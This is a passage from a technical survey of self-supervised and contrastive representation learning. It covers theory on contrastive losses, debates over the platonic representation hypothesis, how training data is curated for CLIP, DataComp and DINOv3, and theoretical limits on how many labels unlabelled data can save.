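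The guarantee assumes that the two photos in a pair are independent apart from their class. Two crops of one beach photo aren't independent in this way, because they share the same dog, sand and light. The guarantee also assumes that the downstream task uses the same classes that generated the pairs.

A description that needs no classes comes from splitting the loss for one photo into two terms:

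−s⁺/τ + log Σₙ exp(sₙ/τ)

The first term is lowest when matching pairs have the same representation, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola called alignment in 2020. The second pushes all representations apart. Wang and Isola proved that with unlimited wrong partners it is lowest when the representations spread evenly over a sphere, which they called uniformity. Together the terms explain why matching pairs stay close and why the representations don't all collapse to one point, but not why photos of the same category end up near each other. An encoder could minimise both terms by mapping both crops of each photo to one point and placing the photos at random on the sphere, with dogs beside lorries.

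HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, identify what could pull different dogs together. They imagine a graph of every possible augmented view of every possible photo, with a link between two views if one photo could produce both. Two French bulldogs may look nothing alike, but a chain of in-between bulldogs connects them, each sharing a possible view with the next. A husky and a Birman cat almost never share one. Their loss is

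L(f) = −2 E[ f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))² ]

where x⁺ is another view of the same photo and x⁻ a view of a random one. Up to a constant, this equals the error in approximating the normalised table of links by products of representations, much as in the factorisation of captions and photos above. The best solution is the one that spectral clustering, an older method for dividing graphs into groups, would compute.

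"Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss" uses a graph that links augmented views of the same image, and proves that the error of a linear probe is at most about α/ρ², leaving out constants and logarithms. Here α is the chance that the best possible classifier gets the category wrong from a single view, and ρ measures how firmly each natural cluster in the graph holds together. If the graph is cut into more parts than it has clusters, at least one part must have a share ρ or more of its links leading outside. If α is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.1, the bound is 1%, but if ρ falls to 0.02, it rises to 25%. Stronger augmentation raises ρ by creating more overlap between views, but it also raises α, because a crop that shows only brown fur could come from a dog or a bear. The bound also requires the representation to have more than twice as many dimensions as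 the graph has clusters.

The graph covers all photos that could exist. A graph built only from the training set would be nearly empty, because two actual photos almost never produce the same crop. HaoChen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the network can represent the best solution but belongs to a family too limited to fit arbitrary data, so their guarantee depends on the network as well as the images.

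### The links missing from web pairs

The same analysis works for captions if one side of the graph holds the photos and the other the texts. According to *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023), the downstream error then depends on how often the photo and text in a pair disagree about the category, and on how well connected the graph is. Filtering the pairs helps reduce the disagreements, and varying the captions helps connect the graph. The benefit of varied captions fits the earlier experiment in which CLIP gained almost four points on COCO by using one of five captions, chosen at random, at each step.

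Web data breaks the assumption about connections. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) proves that CLIP's loss amounts to a generalised spectral clustering of the photos and texts. If ten dog photos all have the text "dog", that text connects them. But "Biscuit after her first swim" probably occurs once, attached to one photo, and the paper notes that the graph may contain a "huge number of isolated edges". If the graph has only isolated pairs, any arrangement that joins the pairs and spreads them out is equally good, so the result doesn't imply that dog photos will be grouped together.

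CLIP works anyway, presumably because its encoders respond similarly to similar inputs. Two captions that mention a swim get related representations before the loss compares them, and so do two photos of wet fur. The paper makes a similar point, that CLIP uses strong encoders with good prior knowledge of such data. None of these proofs measures how much this property of the encoders contributes to the result.

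### Do different models learn the same thing?

If the best scores reflect how often things occur together, networks trained on different data might arrive at similar representations. Huh and colleagues propose that they do, and that larger models trained on more tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's ideal forms. Their mathematical argument assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one text, and that neither loses any information. Two pictures then occur together as often as their matching texts do, so the two pairs have the same pointwise mutual information. They concede that real pictures and texts carry different information, and that no photo, for example, conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

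To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images in more similar ways. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model, and measured the fraction shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

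Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the agreement between vision and language models arises mostly because the collections searched are small. In a small collection, both kinds of model match a car to any other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items and kept the same 1,024 queries, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind (two vision models, or two language models) stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions brought them closer, but the improvement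 stopped at 100 to 250 words.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that several common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and rise as the representations get longer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image-text pairs to measure the score expected by chance, and counted only the excess. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues reply that checking ten neighbours among about a thousand items is a coarse test. Among language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks resembled each other more than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on one similarity score), so some of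 the similarity comes from the shared architecture.

Two studies from November 2026 are more favourable. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models do continue the upward trend if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement stays far below that between models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the change to a model's internal state that most raises the chance of producing that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly maps a language model's changes onto a vision model's. Adding a rotated change to a vision-language model's internal state for one region of an image made the model name a different object there. This last experiment is weaker evidence about models that have only seen images, because vision-language models have also trained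 on text.

### A theorem about convergence

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the hypothesis in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. In their setting, a JEPA trains an encoder to give the two halves of a pair similar representations while keeping the representations spread out overall. A JEPA trained on images and another trained on texts then learn the same representation up to a rotation, which leaves all cosine similarities unchanged.

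The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each fully recoverable from its image and from its text. It also assumes that any two states are paired as often in the image data as in the text data, and that training reaches the exact optimum, which is unique apart from rotation. Under these conditions the proof takes one step, because the two encoders minimise the same function written in different coordinates.

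Balestriero and LeCun conclude that the choice of pairs matters more than scale. Two descriptions of one scene share only the scene, but two pieces of one description also share its wording. An encoder that stores the wording uses capacity on information that no rotation can match to an image. They argue that predicting the next word has the same flaw, because the start and the continuation of a document share an author and a style. They trained the same 33-million-parameter text encoder with each of these three methods on the same texts, and measured its agreement with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia images.

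| Training signal | Texts of 2.16 million images | Texts of 50 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of one image | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Two pieces of one description | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Next word | 0.071 | 0.079 |

Training on paired descriptions needed 21.6 million samples to match what next-word training reached with 900 million, about 42 times as many. A 109-million-parameter encoder trained this way on the texts of 940 million images scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times its size, scored 0.154. The comparison with Qwen is uneven because two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning model that had seen the image, so the encoder trained on descriptions of visible things and Qwen on general text. The 42-fold difference doesn't have this weakness, since both methods used the same texts.

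Within weeks, two papers criticized the theory. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, takes the phrase "two observations of one scene" literally. If each pair shows the same state twice, no pair links different states, and the loss is zero for every well-spread representation. With 60 states and 8 numbers per representation, the set of optimal solutions has 436 dimensions, while the rotations of any one solution account for only 28. Two perfectly trained encoders could therefore learn unrelated representations. This is the problem of isolated pairs again. The theorem also allows pairs that link different but related states, which can make the optimum unique, but Li notes that the experiments don't establish this. The experiments also violate the assumption that a caption determines its scene, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge.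 Li still accepts them as evidence that some kinds of pairs align better than others.

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, studies SIGReg, the bell-curve penalty that the experiments used as their spreading term and that LeVLJEPA also uses. The proof that the optimum is unique doesn't cover this penalty. An encoder that responds only to the scene has at most one output value per scene, and a few values fit a bell curve badly. Letting the output also vary with lighting or wording improves the fit. Xu constructs cases in which this improvement outweighs the increase in the rest of the loss, so every optimal encoder keeps the irrelevant variation.

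Xu also shows that features that match scenes more closely can be less useful for prediction. In a toy task, the next word depended partly on a detail that varied within a scene. The JEPA matched the scenes far better than a next-word model did, but a linear classifier on its features predicted the word worse, with an average penalty of 0.674 against 0.387 for the next-word model. When the detail had no effect on the word, the JEPA did slightly better.

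### Written words in image-only models

Gjølbye and colleagues found that the two largest DINOv3 models place countries near their capitals. To see how much similar spelling could explain, they ran the same tests on an untrained network. From the shapes alone, it placed a word among the ten nearest neighbours of one that differed by a single letter in 33% of cases, but it found only 2% of capitals. In the two DINOv3 models, about a third of a brand's ten nearest brand names came from its own industry, twice the rate expected by chance and about the same as in CLIP.

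They also tested whether a printed word lies near pictures of the thing it names. For 200 ImageNet categories, they measured how printing the category's name on a photo changed the photo's representation, then compared that change with the average representation of the category's photos. In DINOv3-H, the second-largest DINOv3 model, the correct category was among the ten closest of 1,000 for 64.5% of the names, against 85.5% for CLIP and 2% for a 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO. The alignment barely changed when they used only category photos with no detected writing. The researchers can't explain why the largest DINOv3 model reached only 32.5%, although DINOv3-H was trained to imitate it.

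DINOv3 may learn something about what written words mean from its training on crops. If one crop of a zoo photo shows the word "tiger" on a sign and another shows the animal, the loss pulls their representations together, much as CLIP's does with a photo and its caption. The study doesn't test this, but it found that further training on captioned images without visible writing raised DINOv3-H's success at finding synonyms from about 2% to 11%, in a version of the test with four printed images per word. The other image-only models' scores hardly changed.

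## How much human judgement is hidden in unlabelled web data?

A dog owner who posts a beach photo decides when to press the button, where to put the dog in the frame, which shot to post and what to write underneath. In *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Lao (2026) argues that such decisions supervise a model even if nobody adds a label. Lao's examples come from ordinary Google image searches, where most of the tigers appear in the middle of the picture in a standard pose and the handles of the cups tend to point to the right.

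Image-only training relies on photographers' habit of framing a single subject. DINO and SimCLR match crops of one photo, which makes sense if the crops show the same thing, as they usually do when a dog fills the frame. In a picture of a crowded street, one crop may show a bus and another a fruit stall, but the loss still pulls their representations together. According to Lao, the ImageNet accuracy of DINO-family models rises with more object-centred training images but drops when the extra images are more generic. The choice of augmentations also contains human judgement, since mirroring an image leaves a dog recognisable but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

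Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, used one method, iBOT (DINO's loss plus the hidden-patch loss that DINOv3 also uses), to train models on several image collections. Each model processed 400 million images, counting repeats. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, averaged over about two dozen classification tasks, was 66% for ImageNet, about 59% for Flickr photos and about 50% for video frames from head-worn cameras. ImageNet was by far the smallest collection, with 1.3 million pictures, compared with 15 million from Flickr and 38 million from the head-worn cameras. The head-camera average includes two extra tasks, and ImageNet probably resembles the test photos more, so the gap doesn't measure framing alone.

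### CLIP's 500,000 search queries

OpenAI built its own collection for CLIP because existing ones were too small or too messy. Radford and colleagues considered a set of 100 million Flickr photos, but many had automatic filenames as titles or camera settings as descriptions, and only 15 million had a title or description in natural English.

They therefore drew up 500,000 queries and searched public web sources for pairs whose text contained one of them. The list starts with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet entries still missing. Each query could supply at most 20,000 pairs. The collection would hold 10 billion pairs if every query had reached that limit, but it holds 400 million, so most queries fell far short.

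OpenAI never released the collection. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt the procedure at Meta and called the result MetaCLIP. They had to estimate OpenAI's unpublished cut-offs for two-word phrases and article titles. Their pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and matching against the list removed about half of the English ones. Among the remaining 1.6 billion pairs, about 16,000 queries accounted for some 95% of matches, while 114,000 queries matched nothing.

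The limit of 20,000 corrects this imbalance. For each query in a caption, a program keeps the pair with a probability of 20,000 divided by the query's number of matches. The word "photo" had 54 million matches, so it gives a pair a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. A caption that reads only "photo 3" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance from the two queries combined, because "3" had 30 million matches. A pair is always kept if its caption contains a query with fewer than 20,000 matches. The rule therefore favours captions that contain rare words or mention several things.

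Xu and colleagues tested each step by training the same small CLIP model on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats.

| Training pairs | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all languages (1.1 billion) | 54.1% |
| Common Crawl, English only (400 million) | 57.4% |
| Matched to the queries, no limit (400 million) | 60.8% |
| Matched to the queries, with the limit (400 million) | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's original collection (400 million) | 63.4% |

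Matching raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and the limit raised it by another 4.7. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs without a limit gave only 61.9% accuracy, which was worse than training on a balanced selection a quarter of the size. The exact limit mattered little, since 15,000 and 35,000 gave almost the same ImageNet score.

This procedure relies on a great deal of earlier human work, although Xu and colleagues present it as one that keeps human assumptions to a minimum. Nobody looked at the pictures and no trained model chose them, but the queries came from Wikipedia and WordNet, whose editors and compilers had already removed misspellings and poor writing. The result was worse when the team instead used the 500,000 most frequent terms from the web captions, because that list was full of both. ImageNet's categories are also WordNet entries, so the query list covers every category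 on the test.

Balancing captions by a list of words doesn't balance what the pictures show, since twenty thousand captions containing "beach" might all accompany similar sunsets. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) therefore balances the captions with MetaCLIP's method and the images by clustering them and sampling across the clusters.

### Pairs chosen by CLIP

The open project LAION used CLIP itself to filter its data. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they collected images with alt text from Common Crawl and discarded tiny files, duplicates and any text shorter than five characters. They then ran CLIP on every remaining pair and dropped those with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This left about 413 million pairs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a later version with 5.85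 billion pairs became part of the most common open substitute for OpenAI's data.

Simple rules can remove useful data. Xu and colleagues point out that a five-character minimum deletes the caption "dog". The similarity threshold may also delete "Biscuit after her first swim", which doesn't mention a dog. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that LAION imitates OpenAI's collection but filters its data with OpenAI's model, CLIP. OpenAI's query list therefore influences LAION through what CLIP learned from it. The imitation was imperfect, and LAION's 400 million pairs gave 60.0% in Xu and colleagues' test.

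Comparisons like these are easier when only the data varies. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest in which everyone trains the same CLIP model with the same code and the same amount of computation, and chooses only the training data. They provided 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, after removing unsafe material and near-copies of test photos and blurring faces. Because the computation is fixed, a contestant who keeps half the pairs trains on each one twice. Each model is then scored on 38 tests without further training.

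At the largest size, training on the unfiltered pool gave 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Filtering with LAION's rules added 3.2 points, and keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity added 4.1. The best filter added 6.9 points by combining CLIP similarity with a comparison to ImageNet's photos. For the comparison, the organisers used CLIP to sort the pool's images into 100,000 groups and kept only groups that were the closest match for at least one ImageNet training photo. This didn't use ImageNet's labels, but it still relied on human judgement, because people had chosen ImageNet's photos by searching for each category and voting on which results to keep.

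Filtering helped more when less computation was available. With a tenth of the pool and a tenth of the training examples, the same combined filter raised accuracy from 45.9% to 63.1%. Random selections never beat the full pool, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept.

Any filter also favours some uses over others. At this smaller size, Gadre and colleagues kept only images whose captions contained an ImageNet category name. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 points, but the average score on tests of matching photos with text fell from 41.9% to 35.2%.

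### Filters trained on human-checked pairs

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose image-caption pairs. They trained OpenAI's CLIP further on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked. They then fine-tuned it on COCO, on a smaller set of captioned photos and on ImageNet, with each ImageNet label turned into a short caption. They used the resulting network to score every pair in the DataComp pool and kept the top 15%.

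The next table shows the results for each way of choosing pairs, using the same size of image encoder and about 13 billion training examples. The figures come from the DataComp, MetaCLIP and filtering-network papers, whose training settings differ slightly, so differences of less than a point mean little.

| Training set | How the pairs were chosen | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp pool | Safety checks, removal of test photos | 72.3% |
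| LAION-400M | CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 | 72.8% |
| OpenAI's 400 million | Query list with a limit | 75.5% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | Rebuilt query list with a limit | 76.2% |
| MetaCLIP, 1 billion | Same list and limit, larger pool | 79.0% |
| DataComp, 1.4 billion | CLIP similarity and likeness to ImageNet photos | 79.2% |
| Fang and colleagues, about 2 billion | Network trained on human-checked pairs | 81.4% |

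MetaCLIP matched the best DataComp filter by using a list of words and a larger pool, without running any model on the images. Human-checked pairs gave the highest score, but their lead over DataComp's own filter was 2.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 on the average of all 38 tests.

When Fang and colleagues trained the final model directly on the checked pairs and pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP, it reached 77.4%. The checked pairs helped more when used to train the filter, and adding them back to the filtered set made no difference (81.3%). The filter also needed very clean training data. In tests with filters trained on 10 million pairs each, replacing even a small part of a clean set with raw web pairs made the filter much worse. A model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict how well it would filter.

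The fine-tuning step shows that labels can reach a model through the choice of its data. In a test with a smaller encoder, a model trained on web pairs that the filter selected before fine-tuning scored 72.9% on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on COCO, the other captioned photos and ImageNet's labels, the filter selected different pairs, and the model trained on them scored 76.2%. The average over the 38 tests fell slightly, from 61.2% to 60.9%, so the improvement was mostly in recognising ImageNet's categories.

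### Captions that models rewrite

Instead of discarding an image with a bad caption, developers can use a vision-language model to write a new one. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a typical pipeline built on images from LAION and DataComp. A program first removes blurred, tiny or oddly shaped images. Several models then write candidate captions in response to different prompts, and a formula scores each caption on how well it distinguishes its image from others and how much information it contains. The developers choose how much weight to give each score.

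The original web caption is still useful to the model that rewrites it. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) compared CLIP models trained on rewritten text and found that they scored 40.2% on ImageNet when the rewriting model was given both the image and its web caption, and 37.6% when it was given only the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of everyday things, the score fell from 89.8% to 83.8% without the caption. The choice of rewriting model made less difference, with ImageNet scores between 39.9% and 41.2% for models that were given the caption. One of the rewritten descriptions identifies a painting of water lilies as a Monet from 1897–1899, which is easier to copy from a caption than to work out from the image.

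Bad data may also be useful if the model is given a measure of its quality. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *LACON*, trained an image generator on unfiltered pictures, with each picture's quality scores, such as the probability of a watermark, as an additional input. The generator learned to distinguish good pictures from bad ones, and produced better images than generators trained only on filtered data with the same amount of computation. Liang and colleagues studied only generators, so the result may not carry over to encoders like CLIP. The method still depends on somebody's definition of quality.

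### How Meta chose DINOv3's images

Image-only models can't use a list of words, so their developers select images by appearance. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. They used the earlier model DINOv2 to group similar pictures into 200 million clusters, then grouped those into larger clusters, ending with 25,000 at the fifth level. They sampled evenly across the clusters to get 1.689 billion images, so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones.

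They then added two parts. One contained Instagram pictures that closely resembled images in existing datasets chosen to cover subjects that matter for later uses. The other contained unchanged public research datasets, including both versions of ImageNet and a collection of street scenes. One training batch in ten contained only photos from the 1.28-million-image ImageNet benchmark. These batches contained about 410 million images over the whole run, so the model processed each benchmark photo about 320 times, compared with about twice for a typical picture from the rest of the data.

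To measure the effect, the team trained a model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the main run.

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | iNaturalist species | ObjectNet | Paris landmark search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Clustering only | 85.4% | 81.3% | 72.3% | 85.2% |
| Similar to existing datasets only | 86.7% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 82.7% |
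| Full mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% | 72.8% | 85.9% |

The full mixture gained only 2.4 points over raw data on ImageNet, but 16.9 on iNaturalist, a test of identifying plant and animal species, and 22.6 on finding photos of the same Paris landmark. People post far more photos of themselves and their meals than of rare beetles, so a raw sample probably contains too few examples for an encoder to learn fine differences between species. Choosing pictures that resemble existing datasets helped least on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, perhaps because those datasets mostly contain conventional views.

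The method of selecting web images by their resemblance to curated ones comes from DINOv2. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe how Meta used it to reduce 1.2 billion web images to 142 million, with ImageNet and a collection of landmark images among the reference sets. They class this among pipelines that need no manual labelling. That is right for the new images, but people had already sorted the reference images by hand. The method is still in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports reducing 2 billion web images to 161 million in the same way, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. Retrieval supplied about five sixths of those 161 million images.

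A model described as trained without curation can still depend on selected data. Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO, a large image-only model, on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP. They did not use the captions in training, but each image had been included because its caption matched an entry from Wikipedia or WordNet. Siméoni and colleagues nevertheless describe Web-DINO as scaled up without data curation. Fan and colleagues later added a second filter by using a vision-language model to select charts and documents.

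### Lao's case for disclosure

Lao accepts this use of human judgement but complains that the word "unsupervised" covers too many different situations, so readers can't tell where a model's abilities came from. A new method might appear to discover objects without labels when the ability actually came from a pretrained encoder and the photos chosen for it.

The paper backs this up with counts from computer-vision conferences. At CVPR, the share of papers with "unsupervised" in the title peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025. Because titles are a crude measure, Lao also used a language model to analyse the full text of all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025. The share of unsupervised or self-supervised work rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 22.2% in 2021, then fell to 12.9% in 2025. Lao's team also checked by hand the 287 CVPR papers since 2020 with "unsupervised" in the title.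 A growing proportion relied on a model pretrained by someone else, and much of the time that model came from one of a few families, including DINO and CLIP.

Lao calls the counts descriptive and offers several possible explanations. Methods with weaker assumptions may look uncompetitive beside pretrained ones. Researchers may also no longer mention pretraining because it has become routine, in which case the decline in titles would be a sign of success. The hand check is better evidence for the argument because it shows that the same word now covers both methods that start from scratch and methods that start from CLIP.

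The proposed remedy is a six-item checklist for authors. They would state which pretrained models they used and whether they adjusted them, how large the pretraining data was, and how much it overlapped with the task. They would also describe the data's sources and filters, the augmentations and when these fail, and any tuning on the test data. OpenAI's account of CLIP's data would not fully meet the requirement on filters, because it omits cut-offs that Xu and colleagues had to estimate.

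Lao answers four objections:

- All learning involves human choices, so the distinction is only about words. Lao agrees about the choices and replies that unstated ones make it harder to work out why a method succeeds or fails.
- Web photos are centred and well framed in the same way as the photos people will want to analyse, so models should exploit this. Lao has no quarrel with that, provided that authors say so.
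- Only performance matters. Lao replies that a good score doesn't reveal where the method will stop working.
- More attention to assumptions would split the field. Lao expects the opposite, since methods could then compete with others that make similar assumptions.

DINOv3's data test supports the reply about performance, because data selection hardly changed the ImageNet scores but made a large difference to the results on beetles. The reply about words is weaker, because a checklist records that a human choice exists without measuring its effect. Lao suggests that researchers could eventually add such measurements. Xu, Siméoni and their colleagues already measure these effects by changing one step of the selection at a time, but each test requires training several large models.

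### How close curation comes to labelling

Selecting images takes far less human work per image than labelling them. The query list took a tiny fraction of the 37 million hours that class labels for CLIP's images would have needed at COCO's rate, and it works on a pool of any size. Computation replaces most of the labour. One full-size DataComp training run took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, and the organisers ran more than 300 experiments across all sizes to compare filters. Applying a filter takes little computation by comparison, and Fang and colleagues estimated that training theirs took less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train CLIP.

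Their filter did need people to check data on a large scale, though. If each of the 357 million pairs took a single yes-or-no vote at ImageNet's price of about 2 cents, the checking would have cost about 7 million dollars. These votes are labels in the ordinary sense, since people attached them to examples to train a network. The team saved on labelling by applying the same filter to a pool of 42 billion web pairs, more than 100 for each pair that people had checked.

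A similarity filter also closely resembles ImageNet's yes-or-no votes. ImageNet's workers checked whether an image matched a proposed category, and LAION's filter uses CLIP to check whether an image matches its alt text. The filter can make the same kind of mistake as the workers by accepting a caption that is plausible but wrong.

Selection by queries, clusters or similar images determines which kinds of thing appear in the training data and how often, much as COCO's list of categories did. It doesn't label the species in each photo. Image-only training on more beetle photos makes the differences between beetles easier to learn, but someone still has to name the species before the model can be used to identify a beetle.

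Selecting images matters less when photographers have not already done some of the selecting. Barseghyan and colleagues also trained on 51 million satellite images, many of them near-duplicates showing the same places. With the same amount of training, a random 1.5% of the images, reused many times, beat the full collection by 3.1 points on average. This improvement did not require anyone to judge which images to keep. On ImageNet, where people had already chosen every photo, discarding a random half of the images lowered performance by 4.7 points.

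## What can unlabelled data not settle, even in principle?

Better curation changes what a model can learn, but some questions stay open no matter how many photos a team collects. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photos of red cups, blue cups, red bowls and blue bowls, and someone will later use an encoder trained on it to sort new photos into two groups.

Suppose also that the representation has room for only one yes-or-no distinction. Colour and shape each split the photos in half, and so does a third rule that puts red cups and blue bowls on one side and everything else on the other. The frequencies in the collection give no reason to prefer any of these rules. If the encoder keeps colour, it loses shape, and a user who wants to separate cups from bowls will get about 50% right no matter how many labels they add.

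### Choosing what to ignore

Contrastive training can break the tie by recolouring each photo at random to make two views of it. A red view and a blue view of the same cup then count as a matching pair, and the loss pushes the encoder to represent them alike. An encoder that stored colour or the third rule would fail at this, so only shape works. If the program bent the outlines and left the colours alone, the encoder would learn colour instead. Nobody labels a photo in either case, but whoever picks the augmentation decides what the encoder will ignore. Lao makes the same point about contrastive learning in general, which builds in assumptions about what counts as an object.

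SimCLR's colour shifts train a model to ignore colour, which is reasonable for ImageNet, where a red car and a blue car share a category, but unhelpful for picking out ripe tomatoes. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argued in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the ideal pair of views shares the information a task needs and nothing else, so the best pair depends on the task. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, divided the representation into parts, some of which each stay sensitive to one kind of augmentation that the others ignore. The choice of which augmentations to ignore can then wait until the task is known.

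Some of these choices are based on more than taste. For example, Lao mentions methods that learn depth from the geometry of a scene, where the physical world determines which predictions are consistent.

If the encoder keeps both colour and shape, two labelled images can settle which of them the user means. A red cup marked "yes" and a red bowl marked "no" rule out colour, because both are red. A red cup marked "yes" and a blue bowl marked "no" would fit either meaning. If the user might mean only red cups, the labels must also include a cup of another colour, such as blue.

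With 1,000 independent yes-or-no attributes instead of two, a "yes" label could have 2,000 meanings, because it could stand for either value of any attribute. Each label can at best halve that list, so the user needs at least 11 labels. That is far fewer than ImageNet's 1.28 million, but still more than zero. CLIP can take the instruction in words instead, but it learned those words from captions that people wrote.

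### How many labels can unlabelled data save?

The cup example concerns which question the user has in mind. A related problem is how many labels it takes to learn the answer once the general form of the question is clear. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) compares a learner that has only labelled examples with one that also knows exactly how the unlabelled data is distributed, as if it had seen an unlimited amount.

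Their simplest task has a single number per example. Suppose a cup counts as "short" if its height is below some unknown cut-off, and the labels contain no mistakes. To get an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the two learners need at most this many labels:

labels only: ln(1/δ) / ε

labels and the distribution: (ln(1/δ) + ln 2) / (2ε)

For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the first learner needs 300 labels and the second needs 185. The first learner can put the cut-off at the tallest cup labelled "short". The second, which knows the distribution, puts it between that cup and the shortest one labelled "not short", at the point that splits the cups in that gap in half. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for small errors, knowing the distribution cannot reduce the number of labels the first learner needs by noticeably more than a factor of two.

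The proof stretches the line of heights like a strip of rubber where cups are common and squeezes it where they are rare, until the cups lie evenly along it. Each cut-off remains a cut-off, and no labels change. So every smooth distribution is exactly as hard to learn from as an even one, and clusters or gaps in the original data don't help. On the even strip, the cut-off could be anywhere between two neighbouring labelled points, and only another label narrows the range. The same method works for rules made of several intervals, even with noisy labels, and again unlabelled data saves at most a constant factor.

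Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that this holds for every family of rules. Later results were mixed. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) showed that the reduction in labels can grow without limit if the family of rules is rich enough. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) studies rules that each read off one of n yes-or-no attributes, much like the 1,000 attributes above. For these rules, knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. It gives no such reduction for the family of all possible rules. The general question was still being studied in September 2026. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines whether unlabelled data could remove the extra labels a learner needs to compete with the best error rate it could certify, and whether a practical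 algorithm could achieve this.

Unlabelled data can help if we assume that the labels are tied to the shape of the data. The usual assumption is the cluster assumption, that examples in the same dense clump share a label. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) identifies large classes of problems in which unlabelled data then gives a substantial advantage. Ben-David and colleagues accept that such assumptions can help but warn that the learner usually can't check them. They also show that a common method, putting the boundary where examples are rarest, can fail even when the data comes in two clumps with one label each. If the clumps are two bell curves of different widths, this boundary gives about a quarter more errors than the best one. If the curves are equally wide and overlap heavily, the best boundary runs through the densest point of the data.

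These results cover the worst case, which includes categories nobody would want, such as one made of half the dogs and half the lorries. Photos and the categories people care about fit the cluster assumption far better than such cases do. Even under a strict version of that assumption, Ben-David and colleagues only limit the saving in labels to a factor of d, the number of values that describe each example. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 values, so this limit hardly restricts anything. The results are compatible with the success of DINOv3 and CLIP, but they imply that this success depends partly on facts about photos and people that no theorem about arbitrary data could supply.

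### Independent factors can be mixed without a trace

Instead of choosing between colour and shape, an encoder could store every factor separately, with one number for colour, one for shape and so on. Researchers call this a disentangled representation, and for some years many hoped to get one by training encoders to produce independent numbers. In the cup example, one code for the four kinds of photo stores colour and shape, while another stores colour and the third rule, which groups red cups with blue bowls. Both codes identify every kind of photo, and in both the two entries are independent and evenly split, so independence can't single out the code that stores shape.

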